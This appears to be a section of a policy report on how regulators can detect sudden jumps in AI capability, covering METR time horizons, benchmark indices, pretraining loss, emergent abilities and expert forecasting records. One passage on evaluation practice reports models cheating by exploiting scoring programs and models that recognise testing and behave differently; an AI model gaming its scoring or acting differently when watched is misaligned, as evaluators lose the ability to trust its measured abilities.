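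The measure is based on how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as the time a model can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. A model with a two-hour horizon also cannot do everything a person can do in two hours. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for newcomers to the project, and an employee who knew the code would be faster.

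Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives time horizons of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.9 for GPT-5.2 and 12 for Claude Opus 4.6. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3 times a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about a later update, the original work mentioned that progress might have sped up in 2024, but only six models supported this. The January 2026 update, which had more tasks and models, showed recent models' horizons doubling about every 3.5 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Ten months passed between METR's first suspicion of a faster pace and good evidence for it, and the record horizon grew several-fold in that time.

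When METR calculates time horizons, it treats the time people need for each task as exactly known, although some tasks have only a few successful human attempts and others have none. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, added this uncertainty to the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test that.

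This error is a smaller problem for measuring jumps than for setting legal limits. If a rule applied to "models with a horizon above 20 hours", the threshold could be off by more than a factor of two. Estimates of how far a new model is ahead of the trend are less affected, because much of the error applies to all models alike.

Equal proportional gains in time horizon don't always reflect equal progress, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for a model rises in step with the logarithm of the time it takes people. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though each is a tenfold gain. A model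 whose horizon crossed the 2-to-30-minute range would have appeared to jump, even if its ability had improved only a little.

### An index of many benchmarks

Time horizons are measured mostly on programming tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is broader, combining scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is by comparing models tested on several of them, and models get a higher index for doing well on the harder ones. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI set it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025). A fitted curve for each benchmark converts the index back into an expected score.

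According to Epoch AI, the highest index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Because the faster rise began when the method changed, it seems to reflect a real turning point. But the change was hard to measure from one model. The 90% interval for o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, runs from about 133 to 138, a range equal to ten months of progress at the old rate. The new pace became clear from the trend across several later models.

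Whether the acceleration appears also depends on the test. Epoch AI analysed four measures and found no change of pace in one of them, an index built from a programming benchmark called WeirdML V2. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code, and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not used reinforcement learning to train models for such conditions. If so, the new method improved some abilities far more than others, and a regulator who followed only WeirdML would have missed the acceleration.

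A second change of pace is more disputed. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research.

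Two readers of the charts proposed other explanations. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of forum posts begun in 2024, nostalgebraist separated the index by company and found that the 2024 speed-up was almost entirely OpenAI's. Anthropic's models kept to their old pace until late 2025, when their pace doubled too. On this view each company sped up once, and AI assistance need not be the cause. Anthropic may have sped up later because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that the data also fit a single large jump with the Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate.

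Both alternatives are plausible, but neither writer could see most of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative. Benchmark scores look much the same under either alternative, but the difference matters to a regulator. If Anthropic's pace rose because it caught up on a known method, the faster progress may stop once the method is exhausted. If AI is speeding up the research, the pace may keep rising.

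In the AI Impacts data, the rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. It suggests that regulators should expect more fast progress after a jump.

### The pretraining-loss record

The sharpest break in any AI trend is in pretraining loss, which OpenAI reports as log-perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Pachocki argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text.

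In November, OpenAI published losses for 13 models, all tested on the same set of the company's own code, which it had kept out of training. At METR, Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to these losses. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. This sevenfold speed-up underlies the doubts about a fixed compute threshold. By the AI Impacts method, one year at the new pace equals seven at the old one. The multiple depends on how METR draws the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives a range of four to ten.

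The bend may be sharp because loss had barely improved before it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same loss. Between those releases, OpenAI improved its models mainly through post-training and reasoning. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company spent two years failing to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem around March 2026 and applied its accumulated research all at once. Mowshowitz also mentions concerns about a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens and about how little code the test contains.

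Anthropic's loss curve, published on 4 December, gives some support to gw. Techkoll reports that it also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less markedly than OpenAI's, partly because it had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test data, so their curves can't be compared point by point. Still, if a general breakthrough in pretraining had caused the bend, one might expect the curves to look more alike.

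Meanwhile, a METR research note of 5 December, as summarised by Techkoll, reports no break in early 2026 in either the ECI or METR's own capability index. One possible explanation in the note is that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long chains of reasoning, and that gains of this kind raise benchmark scores but hardly change pretraining loss. Benchmarks would then have kept rising steadily, first through better reasoning and later through better pretraining. This is a hypothesis, but it shows how a regulator relying on benchmark scores could miss a change in how developers obtain capability, if one method takes over just as another slows down.

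### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

Pretraining loss usually falls smoothly as developers add compute, but some abilities seem to arrive all at once. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In one of their examples, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models improved sharply at about 10^23 FLOP. If abilities appear this way, tests on one generation of models may not predict what the next can do.

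Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently, its score is p^10:

| Chance of getting each token right | Score on the whole answer |
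|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

As the left-hand column rises steadily, the score stays near zero and then climbs steeply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct sums, its improvement became smooth. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that exact matching could hide gradual gains.

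Later work suggests that scoring explains much, but not all, of the jumps on benchmarks. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Zhengxiao Du, Aohan Zeng and colleagues, compared models of different sizes at various points in training. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until their pretraining loss fell below a particular value, even under smooth scoring rules. Small models could also do these tasks if their loss was low enough. If that holds generally, loss would predict when an ability will appear better than size does, but a regulator would need to know the critical value for each ability in advance.

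In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues briefly trained small models on a task and used the results to predict whether larger models could do it. In some cases this worked for models trained with up to four times as much compute.

Schaeffer and colleagues have the stronger case about predictability. Someone who measured partial credit would have predicted the improvement in arithmetic. But the practical change can still be sudden, because people often need the whole answer to be correct, as with a telephone number.

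Longer jobs make the effect stronger. If a task has 50 steps that must all succeed, a model that completes 95% of steps finishes the task about 8% of the time, and one that completes 99.5% finishes it about 78% of the time. The second model scores only 4.5 points higher on a benchmark of single steps, but it would be a working tool for an employer or a criminal attempting an attack, while the first would be a novelty.

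Averages can also hide a sudden change on a single task. If a model goes from always failing a task to always completing it, its score on a benchmark of 100 equally weighted tasks rises by only one point. The rise is just as small when the task is dangerous, and an index built from 41 benchmarks may dilute it further.

Grace describes a similar case from history. Aeroplanes improved for years without affecting the speed record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly the 1,600 miles or so without stopping. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown managed it in 1919, their average speed was about four times that of the fastest liner. The record jumped because the aeroplane's range, which had been increasing gradually, was now long enough to cross the ocean.

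### What makes a score misleading

Benchmarks stop being useful once models do well on them. Epoch AI estimates that this tends to happen within one to three years, and its fitted curves show that it happens fastest on benchmarks where a small rise in the index brings a large rise in the score. A model that reaches the ceiling could be slightly or vastly better than its predecessor.

METR has had the same trouble. Its January 2026 update acknowledged that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do (METR, 2026). This made the jump to Claude Mythos Preview hard to measure. Going from 12 hours to 16 takes about six weeks at a doubling time of 3.5 months, and METR published the two results about 11 weeks apart. If the new result were exactly 16 hours, the model would seem slightly behind the trend. But 16 hours was a lower limit, so the model might have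 been far ahead of it.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, reports that models useful for AI research are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including some that require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of the results useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models' time horizons still rose exponentially on tasks with answers that a computer can check, which are also the tasks that suit reinforcement learning best. A jump on such tasks may therefore overstate how much models' other abilities have changed.

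Test questions can also leak into training data. Weights & Biases, which makes tools for machine-learning engineers, explains that models trained on internet text often see benchmark questions, or close variants, before testing. This is why OpenAI relied on its own private code to judge GPT-4.5. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI measured the effect of leakage by writing about a thousand new school mathematics problems in the style of a popular benchmark. Several families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, but the leading models did about as well on both sets. Leakage is thus more likely to cause a false alarm about a weak model than to explain a record score by a leading one.

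Scores depend on how testers word their requests and which tools they provide. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) reports that adding "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic questions raised the same GPT-3 model's score from 17.7% to 78.7%. Anyone who had tested the model only the ordinary way would have greatly underestimated it. Comparing that lower score with a later model's score on the reworded questions would have shown a jump that was partly due to the wording.

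METR tries to avoid this by first working with each model on a small set of practice tasks. It chooses the software that gives the model its tools, and corrects failures that have nothing to do with ability. Afterwards its staff check for runs in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting the scoring program. These steps make comparisons fairer, but they rely on judgement. Some models can recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently, so a low score doesn't prove that the model lacks an ability.

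These weaknesses matter legally because the EU already gives benchmarks a role. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which regulators are to assess with technical methods that include benchmarks. The compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them. In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre published six studies, including the one on compute thresholds and another on what safety benchmarks can contribute to evaluating systemic risk. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) also lists studies on how to identify high-impact capabilities and how to account for changes in a model's behaviour. It makes sense to study safety benchmarks and high-impact capabilities separately, because a model can lead on general benchmarks without being especially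 dangerous, and a safety benchmark may cover a particular danger without showing that a developer has found a new way to obtain capability.

### False alarms and lead time

As a rough illustration, suppose a regulator flags every model that appears to be at least six months ahead of the trend. As in the invented example, a twofold error in a time horizon equals six months of progress. If 90% of measurements are within a factor of two of the true value, 5% of the models that are exactly on the trend will still appear at least six months ahead. Among 96 such models, that gives about five false alarms. If there are also four important models, and two of them show a jump that testers can detect, the regulator will raise about seven flags, of which two are right (a precision of about 29%), and will miss two important models.

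Better measurement would reduce the false alarms, and a regulator could repeat the tests on a flagged model at modest cost. It would do less to reduce the misses, because neither a new method nor a hugely popular product has to top the benchmarks. The AI Impacts list has both false alarms and misses, since it includes a loss-making ship and leaves out penicillin.

Nobody can be confident that the pace has changed until several models have appeared, as METR's ten-month wait illustrates. Regulators can sometimes gain time by watching the components of an ability. Grace points out that someone following the speed and range of rockets could have predicted that the first intercontinental missile would far surpass the record for delivering a weapon across the Atlantic. For AI, that would mean tracking partial credit and the reliability of single steps to estimate when a whole job is likely to become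 possible.

Benchmark results give less warning than training compute, because a model has to exist before anyone can test it. A developer can test unfinished versions during training, but outsiders usually have to wait for access. Even then, METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a time horizon, and it doesn't measure every model. In May 2026, it had no published horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, all of which were already public.

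## Can experts and forecasters see it coming?

Regulators can ask for expert judgement before anyone has trained a model. In expert elicitation, organisers put precisely worded questions to specialists or practised forecasters and combine the probabilities they give. Many studies also recruit superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Most of them earned their reputations by forecasting geopolitics, and they may know little about AI.

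### How elicitation works

Organisers first have to write questions that can be settled later, which usually means naming a test, a score and a date. Small differences in wording can change the answers a great deal. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked 2,778 AI researchers when unaided machines would outperform humans at every task, and their combined answer gave a 50% chance by 2047. It also asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, and the 50% date was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view and were reacting to the phrasing.

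Survey designers can also misread their own questions. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, has run a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. Its first report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance that AI progress by 2030 would most closely match a "rapid" scenario. But the survey had asked what share of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, illustrates the difference. Suppose an expert believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, and expects the panel to recognise it 90% of the time if it happens and to see it wrongly 20% of the time if it doesn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%. The share of panellists who choose it, which the survey asked for, is a different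 quantity from either of these probabilities.

The error affected one of 18 questions, and FRI corrected the report. It defended the design, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how rapid progress was, while a vote gives a result to score the forecasts against.

Participants normally answer alone first, so that senior or confident people don't sway the rest. In the Delphi method, they then see an anonymous summary of the other answers and reasons and may revise their own, often over several rounds. The organisers then combine the answers, usually by taking the median or the mean. If five experts put the chance of a breakthrough at 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 60%, the median is 4% and the mean is about 15%. Either figure hides the disagreement, so it helps to publish the spread and the reasons as well.

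### Scoring the answers

The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If an event happens, two forecasters might score as follows:

- A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- A forecast of 30% scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49.

A forecaster who always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. But a low score can also come from an easy set of questions. If 4 in 100 models are important, a forecaster who gives every model a 4% chance scores 0.038, which looks excellent. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as the forecasts imply, but the forecasts don't help a regulator tell which models are important.

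Forecasts are often well calibrated when many people forecast many things. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms, where events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time. But the researchers found systematic errors in some highly consequential areas.

Identifying good individual forecasters takes a lot of data. Suppose a type of event happens 70% of the time. A forecaster who always says 60% will have an average Brier score only 0.01 worse than one who always says 70%, but on any single question will score 0.07 worse if the event happens and 0.13 better if it doesn't. It takes roughly 340 independent questions to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence, and nobody has that many resolved questions about AI breakthroughs.

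Some methods nevertheless give more weight to people with better records. The best known is the classical model, which the risk analyst Roger Cooke set out in a 1991 book and researchers have since applied to melting ice sheets and the global burden of disease. Experts first answer "seed" questions whose answers the organisers know or soon will. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, so that the truth should have a 5% chance of falling below the low figure and a 5% chance of exceeding the high one. These figures create four ranges, and over 20 questions the true values should fall into them about 1, 9, 9 and 1 times. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. Counts of 1, 8, 10 and 1 score about 0.97. Counts of 3, 7, 6 and 4, typical of someone overconfident, score about 0.03.

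An expert could pass this test by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so Cooke multiplies calibration by a second score that rewards narrow ranges. The product is the expert's weight, which is set to zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. The method suits fields where the seed questions resemble the real one. For AI, the seed questions will mostly be about whether current trends continue. People who expect them to continue will therefore get the most weight, and they may be the last to expect a paradigm-shifting model.

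### Early forecasts of benchmark scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks from the platform Hypermind, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model scored about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by mid-2025. Steinhardt thought the 2025 figure was surprisingly high. By the June 2022 deadline, a Google model had reached 50.3%, close to the level forecast for three years later. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams on school and university subjects, the forecast for June 2022 was 57% and the result was 67.5%.

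Progress was slower than expected on only one of the four, a test of whether image classifiers could withstand deliberate tampering. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the MATH and MMLU results were at the far upper end of what forecasters had thought possible. In the comments on *AI forecasting one year in*, readers gave two reasons for the misses. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which may have made some forecasts look too confident. And in 2021 nobody had yet published MATH results from models that wrote out their reasoning step by step, or that gave many answers and chose the most common one, both of which helped Google's model.

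Steinhardt had seen the new techniques work by the time he made his own forecasts for June 2023, and he did much better. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th.

FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, was a larger exercise in which 169 specialists and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By 2025, 38 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

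| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On the Olympiad question, a forecast of 8.6% has a Brier score of 0.84, and a forecast of 2.3% has a score of 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. Specialists made the better forecast, but they also thought the result very unlikely.

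Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The median of everyone's answers was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Individuals did not beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend, and even the median forecasts did not beat extending the trend. Extending trends had the same advantage in the older technology forecasts.

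### Before and after a new method

In one survey, the median forecast for an AI maths score at the end of 2025 was exceeded within weeks. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 to forecast the end of 2025. Midway through the survey, OpenAI announced o3, its second generation of reasoning model, and the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, jumped from 2% to 24%. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports that this score was already higher than the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who responded before the announcement.

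Forecasts became higher after the announcement. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the medians for the whole survey with the results:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering; expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
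| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These benchmark forecasts are the best in the record. Respondents made some of them knowing that reasoning models worked, so they were extending a trend by a single year. But o1-preview came out before the survey opened, so people who answered in early December had seen the new method and still underestimated it.

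The 2021 forecasts followed the same pattern. In both cases, people predicted well once a new method had produced results and poorly just before. The questions were about scores and dates, so they gave forecasters little chance to predict the method itself. Someone who expected a new technique could only enter a higher number, and the published median would not show why.

A few people expected far more than the crowd did. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted the kind of rapid progress in mathematics that followed, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Like the stories about rejected papers, one correct prediction is weak evidence of how well experts can foresee such advances.

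### Forecasts overtaken within months

Biologists and biosecurity specialists made a more serious kind of error. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 of them, along with 22 top generalist forecasters, how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that o3 had already matched such a team by April 2025, within months of the survey. So the capability that the experts linked to a fivefold increase in risk arrived at least five years earlier than most participants expected.

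LEAP has had this problem repeatedly. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% just after the survey closed. But one reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, that GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and that four earlier models had between them solved three.

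In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year, from a baseline of 1.5 hours. Experts forecast 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

The forecasters' largest error was in mathematics. LEAP asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carried a $1 million reward (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the problem on the Navier–Stokes equations,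 which describe how fluids flow. Benjamin Todd, a LEAP panellist who was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel, had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027 (Todd, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026).

Early results of this kind exaggerate how pessimistic forecasters are. If a question asks whether something will happen by 2040, it can resolve in 2026 only if the event has already happened, so forecasts that prove too optimistic will stay unscored for years. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) measured the effect in 435,259 Metaculus forecasts about 2,018 events. Only 35 of the events had resolved before their scheduled date, but including them made events appear 1.47 percentage points more frequent at a given forecast probability. The distortion could be much larger for a panel as young as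 LEAP. It doesn't explain the misses on MATH and MMLU, because those questions had fixed dates that have passed.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest surveys cover the distant future, and researchers have repeated them with nearly identical questions, so changes in the answers are informative. In the combined forecast from 2016, machines had a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 forecast and 2047 in the 2023 forecast, a shift of 13 years in about one year.

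ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys, so researchers were probably reacting to models they had seen. If so, a regulator can treat such a shift in forecasts as confirmation that something important has happened, but not as a warning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises another possibility, that experts habitually place human-level AI some 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they are asked. The exact years also depend on how the answers are analysed. Each person gives a few pairs of years and probabilities, and analysts must use judgement in fitting a curve to each person's answers and again in combining the curves, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines*.

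In December 2024 another round of the survey reached over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. According to Todd, their median forecast for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize Problems was around 2054, about 28 years too late.

### Why forecasts of capability were too low

Todd's account of his own errors probably applies to others. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he placed many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underrated proportional growth. Suppose a score has doubled from 2% to 4% in six months. If it gains another two points every six months, it will reach 8% after a further year, but if it keeps doubling, it will reach 16%. A forecast of continued doubling will be wrong once the score nears 100%, but it will be much closer in the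 early stages, when a warning is most useful.

Superforecasters made larger errors than specialists on AI in the 2022 tournament, perhaps because expecting little change works well in most fields. They did better than specialists where technology progressed less than expected. A kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the specialists' median was almost twice the superforecasters'. The specialists seem to have believed more strongly in their own field's progress, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

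Superforecasters have since changed their minds. In LEAP's 2026 survey, they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years before the date experts gave.

### Where forecasters expected too much

By contrast, forecasters have overestimated many effects outside the laboratory. Open Philanthropy analysed a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes and found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in measures of research output and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. The AI Digest respondents overestimated by a factor of about three how many Americans would name technology as the country's main problem.

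Famous public predictions have done badly too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website, had settled five by September 2026 and judged four of them wrong. Those four included Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that AI would surpass radiologists within five years and Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site chooses predictions that attracted attention, which are likely to be bold.

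Businesses have paid for AI sooner than forecasters expected, but jobs and the wider economy have changed more slowly. Revenue was almost double the forecasts in the AI Digest survey. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. But he notes that most forecasters rightly expected little effect on GDP or employment so far. A regulator shouldn't assume that a capability that arrives early will also affect society early.

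### Judging a model that already exists

Almost all of this evidence concerns when a capability will arrive. Regulators more often need to know what an existing model can do and whether it matters. Experts have far more information for judging an existing model, but few studies have tested how well they do it.

The best test comes from a laboratory trial by Active Site, a nonprofit. It randomly divided 153 novices into two groups and gave them eight weeks to attempt the work involved in reconstructing a virus. One group had the internet, and the other had the internet and several language models from the summer of 2025, some without their biosecurity safeguards. Before the results came out, FRI asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report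 the median answers:

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical respondent expected the models to more than double the success rate, but the group with models did slightly worse, by a difference small enough to be chance. The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts, though this ranking is uncertain because there were only 17 of them. They may have forgotten how hard simple laboratory tasks are for beginners.

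Biology specialists expected a high score on a virology test later than it came, but they expected practical help from models of the same generation too soon. The two findings are compatible because there is an evaluation gap between test results and practical use, and experts seem to be poor at estimating its size. One trial can't settle how well experts judge models in general, but it suggests that a regulator with a finished model should run an experiment rather than poll specialists about its outcome. Parry and colleagues found that respondents agreed more after seeing the trial's results and each other's forecasts, and that 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak.

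### Forecasts in European rules

The EU already asks developers to forecast. The safety chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers of the most capable models a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories divide each serious risk into tiers and say which safeguards each tier requires. They also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of years or a probability distribution, and they must explain it and state their assumptions. The code also suggests that they consider forecasts of algorithmic efficiency, compute and data, and consult expert panels, when they analyse a risk.

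This is a sensible use of forecasting, because the estimate gives a developer time to prepare safeguards. But forecasts of timing have usually predicted dates that were too late. A company that had relied on the virology panel would have planned safeguards for the 2030s and needed them in 2025. Regulators could offset this by asking for the date by which there is a 10% chance of reaching the next tier, as well as the most likely date, and by comparing past estimates with what happened.

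The code lets signatories draw on surveys and forecasts they produce with other providers. They already meet in a taskforce chaired by the Commission's AI Office, which would be an obvious place to pool such estimates. Pooling would reduce individual errors, as it did in the 2022 tournament, but not errors the whole industry shares.

AI may soon make forecasts cheap enough for regulators to update them constantly. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that leading models still fell short of the best human forecasters. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that by July 2026 FRI judged AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on its own benchmark. Alexander (2026) cautions in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that this success is on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. Safety regulators ask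 conditional questions, such as how much an epidemic's probability would rise if a model gained a certain skill, and researchers don't yet know how far the success extends to those.

### Who counts as an expert

Critics object that the choice of experts can decide the answer. People who are good at building AI systems aren't necessarily good at forecasting, and people who answer surveys may differ from those who ignore them. AI Digest recruited most of its survey respondents through its newsletter and social media. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would go extremely badly. Their benchmark forecasts were still fairly accurate, and those who expected human-level AI soon did about as well as those who didn't, so their long-term views seem to have had little effect on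 their short-term accuracy.

The most accurate forecasters in the 2022 tournament held no consistent view about long-term risk, so a regulator can't use forecasters' accuracy on benchmarks to judge whose predictions about catastrophe are right.

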